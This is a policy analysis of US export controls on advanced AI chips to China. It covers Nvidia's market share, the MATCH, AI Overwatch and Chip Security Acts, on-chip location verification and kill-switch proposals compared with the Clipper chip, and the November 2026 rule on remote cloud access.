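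Chinese chipmakers held 41 per cent of China's market for AI servers in 2025, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills 2026). Nvidia's share fell from about 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2025. These figures probably understate Chinese developers' reliance on Nvidia, because they leave out chips the developers rent abroad. The H20 restriction also made 2025 an unusually bad year for Nvidia.

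The best-known Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend line. In September 2025 Huawei announced that its next chip, the Ascend 950, would arrive in 2026 and perform 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP would be

1,000 × 8 = 8,000

or about half that of the H200. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips together, which uses more electricity and requires more factory output. Bloomberg reported that month that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its existing 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as the year before. These are a company's plans, and they do not show how many working chips its customers received or how well the software ran on them.

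DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed for China before the 2023 rules stopped their sale. Mills also presents the model as a sign of what Chinese developers can do with domestic chips, but it is good evidence only that developers can use less computing power, not that they can do without Nvidia.

Fragmentation is therefore only partial. Suppliers sought permission to send 3.4 million chips to China, which suggests that buyers there want them, although they may have asked for more than they needed because they expected rationing. Beijing would also have no need to restrict imports if Chinese companies already preferred Huawei's chips.

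### Did the controls speed up substitution?

Huang has long argued that broad controls push other countries to build their own technology and cost American companies the income that pays for research. The fall in Nvidia's share of the Chinese market since 2022 fits this argument. Companies that could no longer buy the best foreign chips bought Chinese ones instead, and their orders gave Huawei money and experience.

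Supporters of the controls answer that China had chosen self-sufficiency long before they began. The government created a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and made domestic chips a goal of its industrial plan the next year. Huawei launched its first large Ascend chip in 2019, three years before the AI chip controls. Beijing's refusal to let in the H200s also supports their view, because it would have accepted them if it wanted domestic chips only because it couldn't get American ones.

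The disagreement is about whether Chinese chipmakers lack customers or factory capacity. If they lack customers, each H200 sale takes an order from Huawei and slows its progress. If they already sell every chip they can make, an H200 mostly adds to China's total computing power. Mast takes the second view. At a hearing in January, he warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell freely there, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). In April he and Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said after a classified briefing that the controls had strengthened the American lead (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). Outsiders can't check the briefing, and Mast was already sponsoring a bill to tighten the controls.

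The controls probably sped up substitution, since industrial policy in place since 2014 can't by itself explain a change from 95 to 55 per cent in just three years. But they did not start it, and selling H200s now is unlikely to reverse it while Beijing rations imports. Manufacturing capacity also seems to limit substitution more than demand does, because China can't buy the most advanced lithography machines and Chinese companies' demand for computing power is growing.

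### The MATCH Act and chipmaking machines

If factories are the main limit, controls on the machines inside them slow substitution more than controls on finished chips do. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is based on this reasoning. Chairman Mast said that without the machines China can't make its own chips and probably won't be able to for years, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). The committee approved the bill on 22 April.

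The bill mainly targets ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which print finer circuits by putting a layer of water between the lens and the silicon. A ban on new ones would limit how far Chinese factories could expand, but they would keep the machines they already own.

The ban would also hurt the Netherlands, an ally. China accounted for about a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025, and the Dutch government would have to cooperate or accept that American law reaches a Dutch company. Farrell and Newman warned that heavy use of a chokepoint can drive allies to look for ways around it. That risk seems modest in the short term, because ASML relies on American parts. China would also have more reason to develop its own lithography machines, though it already had plenty of reason after losing access to ASML's best ones.

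### The AI Overwatch Act

Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025 in response to Trump's H200 decision. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) describes a draft that would have required the administration to notify Congress before chips at least as capable as the H20 went to an adversary, much as it does for arms sales. Mast's committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January, six days after the new rule took effect. By then the bill also included a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Some of Trump's supporters complained that the bill undermined his authority.

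By July, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the AI Overwatch Act, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. This made the act much harder to stop, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Nvidia and AMD were still lobbying against the chip provisions in September. On 3 December, the day Huang testified, Senator Tim Scott agreed to add three export control bills, including the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, to the final defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills' sponsors needed. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) credits bipartisan criticism of Huang and Nvidia with winning lawmakers over.

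Neither bill is law yet, though McGuire expects Congress to pass both by the end of the year. The Blackwell ban, which would now last at least 18 months, would stop the administration from extending the H200 arrangement to Nvidia's next generation of chips and take the decision away from the officials Nvidia has been lobbying. The ban would not cover the H200, so the Commerce Department could keep approving H200 sales case by case if Nvidia resumed them and Beijing let the chips in.

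## Location checks and off-switches inside chips

Export controls are hard to enforce once a chip has shipped, so some engineers and lawmakers want to build some of the controls into the chip itself. The chip could then prove its location, count the work it does, or shut down unless it has permission to run. Nvidia already has software that checks location, and Congress is close to passing a law that could require such checks. Stronger controls, such as off-switches, are still mostly designs.

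### Four kinds of control

| Mechanism | How it works | What exists in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | The chip answers signed messages from servers in known places | Nvidia software covering more than 100,000 processors | A legal requirement, and support for many older chips |
| Metering | Circuits on the chip count its calculations | Counters that engineers use for debugging | Counters that the chip's owner cannot alter |
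| Renewable licence | The chip stops when its permission runs out, unless it receives a new one | Published designs | A version ready for commercial chips |
| Remote shutdown | Someone sends the chip an order that disables it | No acknowledged switch in Nvidia's chips | A secure design, and agreement on who could give the order |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated the readiness of 20 such mechanisms and found that those an international treaty would need most are the least mature. Metering is one of them. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers who train a model with more than 10^25 operations, but regulators rely on the developers' own figures. Regulators could check those figures with a meter on the chip. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but the chip's firmware (its built-in software) can access the counters, so an owner might be able to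 falsify them by tampering with the firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

A licence would add a penalty to the meter. In a design by the engineer James Petrie, thousands of small circuits across the chip each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When it runs out, the circuits block essential functions until the owner supplies a new signed licence. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need at most

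10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million

That is 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many circuits, but all of them would be physically exposed. Another design puts a single guard processor in a tamper-proof enclosure and sends all the chip's data through it. This is easier to protect, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

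An owner can avoid a remote shutdown order by disconnecting the chip, but the chip's licence would still expire offline. Mobile networks already have a simpler off-switch, because they can refuse to connect a phone whose serial number is on a list of stolen devices. That would not work for AI chips, since a data centre can train a model without an outside network.

### Measuring distance by delay

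Satellite positioning is a poor way to find a smuggled chip. The signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and equipment costing about $200 can fake them, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from a Washington think tank. It recommends measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
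3. The server checks the signature and the time that has passed.

Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If the round trip takes time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the distance *d* to the chip is at most

*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

Light travels about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum, so a reply that arrives after a 10-millisecond round trip can have come from at most 300,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,500 km away. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, so the limit over fibre is about 1,000 km. The larger figure is safer for enforcement because a radio link could carry the signal at nearly the full speed of light.

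Suppose the server is in Singapore. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km away, so a reply within 13 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the reply travel faster than light. The random number prevents the smuggler from preparing an answer in advance. The signature prevents another computer near the server from answering in the chip's place, unless someone has extracted the secret key.

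The method is less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need to receive a chip's reply in under a millisecond to show that the chip is not in China. Ordinary network equipment can add that much delay, so a chip legally in Hanoi might fail the test.

Using several servers can narrow down the chip's position. IAPS puts the accuracy at between 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the method. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, at Georgetown University, puts it at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The finer estimates depend on assumptions about how fast data normally travels between two places. An owner with a private fibre line could send data faster than assumed and make a chip seem closer to the server than it is, though never closer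 than the speed of light allows.

Location checks would be cheap to set up by the chip industry's standards. IAPS estimated that a system to detect smuggling would cost less than $1 million to build and run for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research indicating that fewer than 500 servers could locate chips with good accuracy worldwide. It also quotes Petrie, who once wrote firmware at Intel, as saying that Nvidia would have little work to do. Petrie advocates hardware controls, but the chips do already have the parts they need to communicate.

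### What a location check can't prove

A reply shows where a chip was when it replied, but not who was using it or for what. If Alibaba used Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia over the internet, they would all have passed the check. The method also can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart, so it would miss a chip that moved from an approved company to an unapproved one nearby.

A missing response is also hard to interpret. A chip may stop responding because it is broken, switched off, disconnected or smuggled into China. Chips stored in a warehouse, as Nvidia said some of Megaspeed's were, can't respond either. Inspectors would still have to visit. But the Bureau of Industry and Security has few inspectors, and they could use a list of several thousand chips that stopped responding in the same month to decide where to start.

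### What Nvidia has built

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, partly from signal delays (carried by The Standard as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*). The software was an optional update for customers who wanted to monitor their own processors, so smugglers had no reason to install it.

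On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the software, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds, such as Megaspeed, mainly rent out AI chips. Customers would use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. By then, Fleet Intelligence covered over 100,000 processors, fewer than Megaspeed alone has reportedly acquired.

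The announcement left out when the requirement starts, which chips it covers and what happens to a customer that refuses. Voltgrid News relays a report that Nvidia supports the signed messages only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. That would exclude the H100 and H200, the chips in the Houston smuggling case. The limit may be Nvidia's choice, because the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for compulsory checks, says working prototypes exist on the H100.

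### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that eight House members from both parties followed on 15 May with a version that would make companies add location technology to AI chips before exporting them. One of the eight, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, had earlier also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters.

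The 2025 draft bill excluded consumer hardware and prohibited any feature that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The bill left stronger measures, such as slowing a chip down remotely, to a later study.

The requirement has also become more flexible. By November 2026 the draft let companies meet it through data centre inspections, their own attestations or location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Faisal says the version that Senator Tim Scott approved in December directs the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the department accepts attestations, the law could leave chips unchanged and rely on the kind of assurance that failed with Megaspeed.

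The House included the act in its final version of the annual defence bill, and on 9 December The Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. China's government had already objected in July, when senators added the act and two other chip bills to their version. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) called the move a new escalation in the two countries' technological rivalry.

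### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also wanted the technology validated at global scale before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because nobody can validate a system at global scale without deploying it. A trial on the chips of a few willing customers would be a reasonable compromise, and Fleet Intelligence already amounts to one.

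Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology wrote in support of the act, according to an NBC News report cited in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. They may expect to sell their services to chip companies that have to comply.

In November 2026 MIT Technology Review reported Foster's account that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement the measures. Newsroom America quotes him summarizing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account. Foster also cosponsors the bill, so he has an interest in showing that it would work.

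His account is believable anyway. Nvidia had publicly acknowledged that it could develop a system to send limited data about a chip's location, and less than three weeks after the report it announced that it would require one. So the claim that location checks are infeasible no longer holds for Nvidia's newest chips. It may still hold for smaller chipmakers, and nobody has tested Nvidia's system against a government that wants to cheat.

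### Backdoors and the H20

China's internet regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 over its H20 chip. They cited unnamed American experts who said Nvidia had mature technology to track its chips and disable them remotely. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulators also mentioned American lawmakers' call for tracking.

Nvidia said in a statement that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The company argued that such features would give hackers a way in. It also called a kill switch "an open invitation to disaster", according to heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*.

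The Chinese regulators published no evidence of a hidden switch, and they had a motive to discourage purchases because Beijing wants companies to buy domestic chips. But they had some reason to worry. A bill in Congress would have required tracking, and one of its sponsors had talked about stopping chips from starting up. A foreign buyer can't easily inspect a chip for hidden functions and has to trust a company that must obey US law.

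In its statement, Nvidia opposed secret backdoors and remote shutdown. That position is consistent with the location software the company now requires, because customers know about the software and run it themselves. Companies and their critics often use "backdoor" for both secret controls and disclosed software, which makes the argument harder to settle.

### The Clipper chip

The US government had tried to put a control into commercial hardware before. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting police listen in with a warrant. The National Security Agency designed the chip's encryption method and kept it secret. Each chip had its own key. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would hold half of it, and a branch of the Treasury would hold the other half.

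A call worked like this:

1. The two phones agreed on a temporary key and used it to encrypt the call.
2. The caller's chip also sent a block of data containing its serial number and a copy of the temporary key, which it had encrypted with its own key.
3. The other chip checked the block and refused to decrypt the call if the block looked invalid.
4. Police with a warrant could read the serial number, collect the two halves of that chip's key, recover the temporary key and listen.

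In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published a flaw in the validity check in step 3. The check relied on a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. This took about 42 minutes on average on the equipment Blaze tested. The receiving chip would then decrypt the message normally, but police would recover a useless key. Few people would wait that long to make a phone call, but the trick was practical for email, which the government planned to cover with related hardware.

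The Clipper chip failed mainly because hardly anyone wanted it. Private buyers didn't have to use it, and free software such as PGP already offered strong encryption without giving the government a key. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a phone whose calls American officials could decrypt. The Justice Department was the only large buyer, and by 1996 the program had effectively ended.

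### How far the Clipper parallel holds

A location check avoids key escrow, the feature people most disliked about Clipper, because the chip keeps its secret key and the server needs only the public half to check the signature. Someone who broke into the server could learn where the chips were and perhaps falsify the records, which would be serious for an army or a company that hides its data centres. But the intruder could not use that information to read the owner's data or stop the chips. IAPS says its proposal would let owners prove their chips' locations without allowing officials to monitor them unilaterally.

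Remote shutdown is much closer to Clipper, and in one respect worse, because a single signing key for shutdown orders could disable every chip that was online. Clipper's keys were different for each chip, and an eavesdropper also needed access to the telephone line. Anyone who stole the shutdown key would have power similar to that of DigiNotar's intruder, but could shut down data centres instead of impersonating websites.

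The flaw Blaze found in Clipper let users block government eavesdropping. It is often cited as evidence for this danger, but it gave outsiders no access. The equivalent for AI chips is an owner who fakes a chip's location, which is leakage rather than compromise. No one is known to have stolen Clipper's keys, though with so few users there was little reason to try. A better example comes from Greece, where intruders in 2004 and 2005 took over functions in Vodafone's telephone switches that were built for lawful police wiretaps. They used them to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

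The market is also different, because a phone buyer in 1994 could refuse Clipper and download free encryption software, while a company that dislikes Nvidia's conditions has no such substitute for its chips. Most buyers would probably accept a location check to get the best hardware. They would have more reason to look elsewhere if the US government could turn off their data centres, and Huawei would then have a strong argument for its own chips.

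### Are mandated controls mandated vulnerabilities?

Opponents of hardware controls argue that requiring them by law would force chipmakers to build in a security weakness, because anything that lets an official override the owner could let an intruder do it too. Nvidia makes this argument about kill switches. It also applies to some extent to location checks, since the new firmware could contain bugs, and a legal requirement would put the same bugs in every chip.

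Supporters reply that chips already send out data about their temperature and power use, so adding location changes little. That is a good answer as long as the software only sends information, but a company could later update the software to accept commands too. The 2025 draft's ban on features that weaken security or disable chips without due process is therefore worth keeping, although a later Congress could still change the law.

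Two changes could reduce the danger of stronger controls but not remove it. Several organisations could each hold part of the signing key, so that stealing one part would be useless. Clipper split its keys this way, but the US government held both halves, so the split protected users much better against thieves than against the government. The penalty could also be milder than shutdown. IAPS mentions slowing the connections between chips, which would make the chips much worse for training large models but leave smaller jobs running.

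A renewable licence removes the need for a shutdown command, but it makes every owner depend on the office that issues renewals. Suppose licences last 90 days and owners renew them after 60. If an attack took the office offline, every chip would have at least 30 days left, which might be enough time for repairs. But a smuggled chip could run for up to 90 days after officials stopped renewing its licence. Shorter licences would disable smuggled chips sooner but leave less time to recover from an attack. The office itself could also refuse renewals to pressure a country in a trade dispute.

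Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors and a check before a chip could connect. He should have to say who would hold the signing key and what would happen to lawful users if the licensing system failed. The Chip Security Act can work without settling either question, which is a good reason to pass location checks first and keep them separate from any power to turn chips off.

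## Cloud providers and the 2026 rule on remote access

Unlike chipmakers, cloud providers can already cut off a customer who is using their chips, but for years US export rules made little use of this ability. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia or Singapore and use them over the internet. Since 19 November 2026, large arrangements of this kind have needed a US licence.

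### Why renting was legal

US export controls cover goods, software and technology that leave the country or change hands abroad. An engineer in Hangzhou can use a chip in Malaysia remotely, without the chip leaving Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

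Some Chinese companies took advantage of this. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" around the controls on shipping chips. Renting avoids both the markup on smuggled chips and the risk that customs will seize them.

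The security argument for allowing remote access was that rented chips stay outside China, where the provider can switch them off in a crisis. But switching them off doesn't take back a model the customer has already trained. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters and fills roughly 700 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about ten minutes.

### What a provider can see

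A provider has to know enough about its customers to bill them and keep the machines running, but it usually knows much less about what they are computing.

| What the provider sees | What it can reveal | How a customer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment details | Who is paying | Use a shell company or a reseller |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Whether the customer could train a large model | Split the order among several providers |
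| Timing | Training keeps chips busy for weeks, while use of a public chatbot rises and falls with the day | Run other jobs to disguise the pattern |
| Network traffic | Training needs constant exchange between chips | Add false traffic |
| Programs and data | What the work is for | Encrypt them, or rent whole machines that the provider's staff can't log in to |

A 2025 case shows how much a provider can learn from the first few kinds of information. In August, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its own business records without reading the customer's files. It found evidence for parts of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands, and disabled some of the unit's services in September. The records gave Microsoft enough evidence to act, but it reviewed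 them only after journalists had reported what the storage was for.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed regulating AI through cloud providers. Providers would secure their customers' models, keep records of large-scale use, check what customers told regulators, and enforce the rules by refusing service. Heim and colleagues argued that providers can already use billing data to identify the few customers big enough to train a leading model, so most customers would be unaffected. They were less confident that a provider could reliably tell one kind of work from another, and warned that a customer could spread its work across several providers.

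### The customer checks proposed in 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule much like the one that makes banks identify their account holders. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to record and verify each foreign customer's name, address, payment method and contact details, and log the IP addresses it connected from. The American companies would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

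The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers under false names. President Biden's order of October 2023 added the requirement to report on AI training. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule.

The 2024 rule would have gathered information without forbidding anything. It would also have missed Singaporean companies such as Megaspeed, unless they were reselling an American company's cloud. The November 2026 rule covers foreign providers and requires permission for large rentals, but it leaves providers to work out who their customers are.

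### What the November rule requires

A company needs a licence if all of these are true:

1. It exports advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, or transfers them within a foreign country.
2. It knows that they are for a data centre that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to restricted customers.
3. Those customers, or their ultimate parent companies, have their headquarters in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

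The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies the rule to data centres "wherever located", so a data centre in Paris that serves Alibaba is covered. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the rule more narrowly, as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

The rule controls the chips rather than the computing service, so the bureau could narrow its 2009 position without abandoning it. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a Malaysian company that buys chips for local customers and then rents them to a Chinese customer needs a licence at that point. This applies even if the company was not a party to the original export, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

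Export controls on chips leave a gap at home, because a chip that an American company buys and runs in Virginia is never exported. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026, would let the bureau regulate remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces the bill partly to a perceived gap in the bureau's powers. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, Wise (2026) expected cloud companies to need stricter customer checks and records of individual transactions.

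As in the Megaspeed investigation, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. Data centres and chip exporters must also carry out "robust due diligence" on who directly or indirectly owns their customers. A provider is therefore at risk if it doesn't ask about ownership, though it has a defence if it asks and is told a convincing lie.

Officials will review licence applications case by case. That is more lenient than the presumption of denial they apply when a Chinese company wants the chips for its own data centre abroad.

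Data centres that were already serving restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. New shipments have needed licences since 19 November, although Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, treated the 90 days as a delay before the whole rule applied. Data centres that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a company that buys new chips every year, but less so to one that has all the chips it needs.

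Morrison Foerster also warns that the rule contains "contestable" assertions about whether some earlier rentals were lawful. Providers had relied on the bureau's published advice for 17 years, so penalties for ordinary rentals in that period would be hard to justify.

### How much computing power is 760 chips?

The number of chips that reaches the threshold is 12,000,000 divided by the chip's TPP. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so

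12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

This is 95 servers of eight chips each. The H200 has the same TPP, so it takes the same number of chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so it takes about 334.

DeepSeek's V3 gives a sense of what a customer could do just below the limit. DeepSeek reported that training the model took 2.788 million hours of work by H800 chips, which have the same TPP as the H100. It used 2,048 of them and finished in about two months. With 759 chips, the same work would take

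2,788,000 / 759 ≈ 3,670 hours

or about five months. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments, and V3 dates from December 2024, so a company could not match today's leading models this way. But the threshold limits how much computing power a customer has at once, with no limit on how long it can keep using it. It therefore slows a patient customer down more than it stops one.

### How a customer could split its use

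Suppose a Chinese company wants 3,000 H100s, about four times the threshold. It could try to divide them in three ways.

A customer could rent 750 chips in each of four buildings that belong to one operator. The rule adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. If the four buildings work this way, the total is 47.4 million TPP and the operator needs a licence. The operator may not need one if it keeps the buildings separate. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether the rule would combine them, and whether to separate the computing that serves restricted customers.

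Renting from four unrelated operators is harder to catch. Each would provide 11.85 million TPP to what looks like one mid-sized customer, perhaps under a different company name, without knowing about the others. The customer could connect the four sites with its own software, although training a model across distant sites is slow because the chips must keep exchanging results. This delay is becoming less of an obstacle. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small language models on separate groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual, with no loss of quality. Running a finished model across several sites is much easier than training one, since each question needs only a few chips.

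The company could also put four subsidiaries in one building. Whether this works depends on whether the bureau counts each customer's chips separately or adds them together. The introduction to the rule could be read either way, since it describes access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If each customer had its own allowance, a data centre could serve dozens of Chinese companies with 750 chips each. If all customers shared one allowance, splitting an order among subsidiaries would gain nothing, but unrelated small businesses would have to share it too. The bureau should say that customers count together, because companies are cheap to create and their real owners are hard to trace.

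Bank regulation deals with the same problem. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. The reports go to one agency, which can add up a person's transactions across banks. The bureau can't do the same under the cloud rule, because a provider below the threshold doesn't have to apply for anything. Requiring providers to report rentals to restricted customers above a tenth of the threshold, or about 76 H100s, would make split rentals much harder to hide. It would also give the US government a detailed record of foreign companies' business, which their own governments might resent.

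The exemption for commercial recommender systems creates another difficulty. Companies can rent any amount of computing power for systems that choose videos or products for users, because the bureau considers these systems less dangerous than advanced AI models. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, needs many chips for recommendations, and it also develops language models, which can use the same chips. If a customer switched from one use to the other, the provider might notice a change in timing or traffic, but it would mostly have to trust what the customer told it.

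### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever will use them. The bureau says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add others. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes this reporting as a monthly duty.

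Garekar expects this to create two classes of cloud provider in Singapore, with local companies waiting for licences while Amazon, Microsoft and Google carry on. One reason to treat them differently is that US officials can more easily inspect and punish an American company. But the exemption also gives those three companies an advantage over smaller rivals that have done nothing wrong. American ownership does not guarantee careful checks either, since a Chinese customer can also use an American company's data centre under a disguise.

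The bureau will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions or tighter export rules. Singapore's government said it was studying the measure and talking to Washington about "trusted access" for its companies. It also said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said her country did not want to be a hub for sending American goods on to China and would examine data centres more closely (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Indonesia asked its industry for comments.

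### What the rule has done so far

Three days after the announcement, Alibaba said the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Its quarterly AI cloud and computing revenue had just risen 53 per cent from a year earlier, to about $9 billion. Much of its AI revenue comes from customers in China, which may limit the rule's effect on the company.

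The research company SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled by early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is more than one and a half times what Alibaba spent on capital investment in its latest quarter, so providers seem to be taking the rule seriously. But a delayed contract may go ahead once the provider has its licence, so the figure doesn't measure how much computing power Chinese companies have lost.

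SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them on rented chips overseas. This is plausible because running a model is easier to keep below the threshold than training one. If it happens, the rule will have moved training, the more sensitive work, to China, where no American company can see it or switch it off. Training at home would still cost Chinese developers more as long as good chips are scarce there.

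John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Serene Nah, who runs the Asian business of the American data centre company Digital Realty, was more cautious and noted that the rule was still interim. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the obvious targets for industry objections are the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

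### Who wrote the rule?

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council ordered and wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

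The bureau may have been distancing itself from a rule it disliked, or the White House may have wanted people to know that others had taken over. Either would fit the events of that month, when Jensen Huang had just resigned from Nvidia and the bureau was facing questions about Megaspeed and its haste over the H200. The statement is good evidence that people inside the government disagreed, but it is unclear what they disagreed about because nobody has published the drafts.

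The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than the idea behind it. The House had passed its own bill ten months earlier, and The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* had reported that officials were preparing a rule. The department published the 132-page rule without first asking for comments.

Who wrote the rule matters because the bureau must now interpret it and decide on licences. If its officials think the rule is a mistake, case-by-case review gives them wide discretion to approve applications. But a company that had captured the bureau would have found it harder to stop a rule that came from two other parts of the government.

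### Two cut-offs in 2025

A cloud provider can also cut off customers who have nothing to do with AI chips. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

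Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to Khan's "disconnection" from its services. This leaves open whether Microsoft closed the account or the court did so to protect everyone else's accounts. The answer makes little difference to other European institutions, because in either case an American president had made a foreign official's email unusable without giving an order to anyone in the Netherlands.

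Two months later, on 18 July 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns 49 per cent. Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and Teams accounts. Nayara was using services it had paid for in India, where EU sanctions have no legal force. It sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services by 30 July.

The EU's sanctions were still in force when Microsoft reversed its decision, which suggests that they had not clearly required the suspension. A company tends to drop a sanctioned customer when serving it risks large fines and the company loses little by dropping it. ICANN could refuse Ukraine's request in 2022 because no government with power over it had ordered it to act. Microsoft does business almost everywhere, so many governments can put pressure on it, and it can act within hours.

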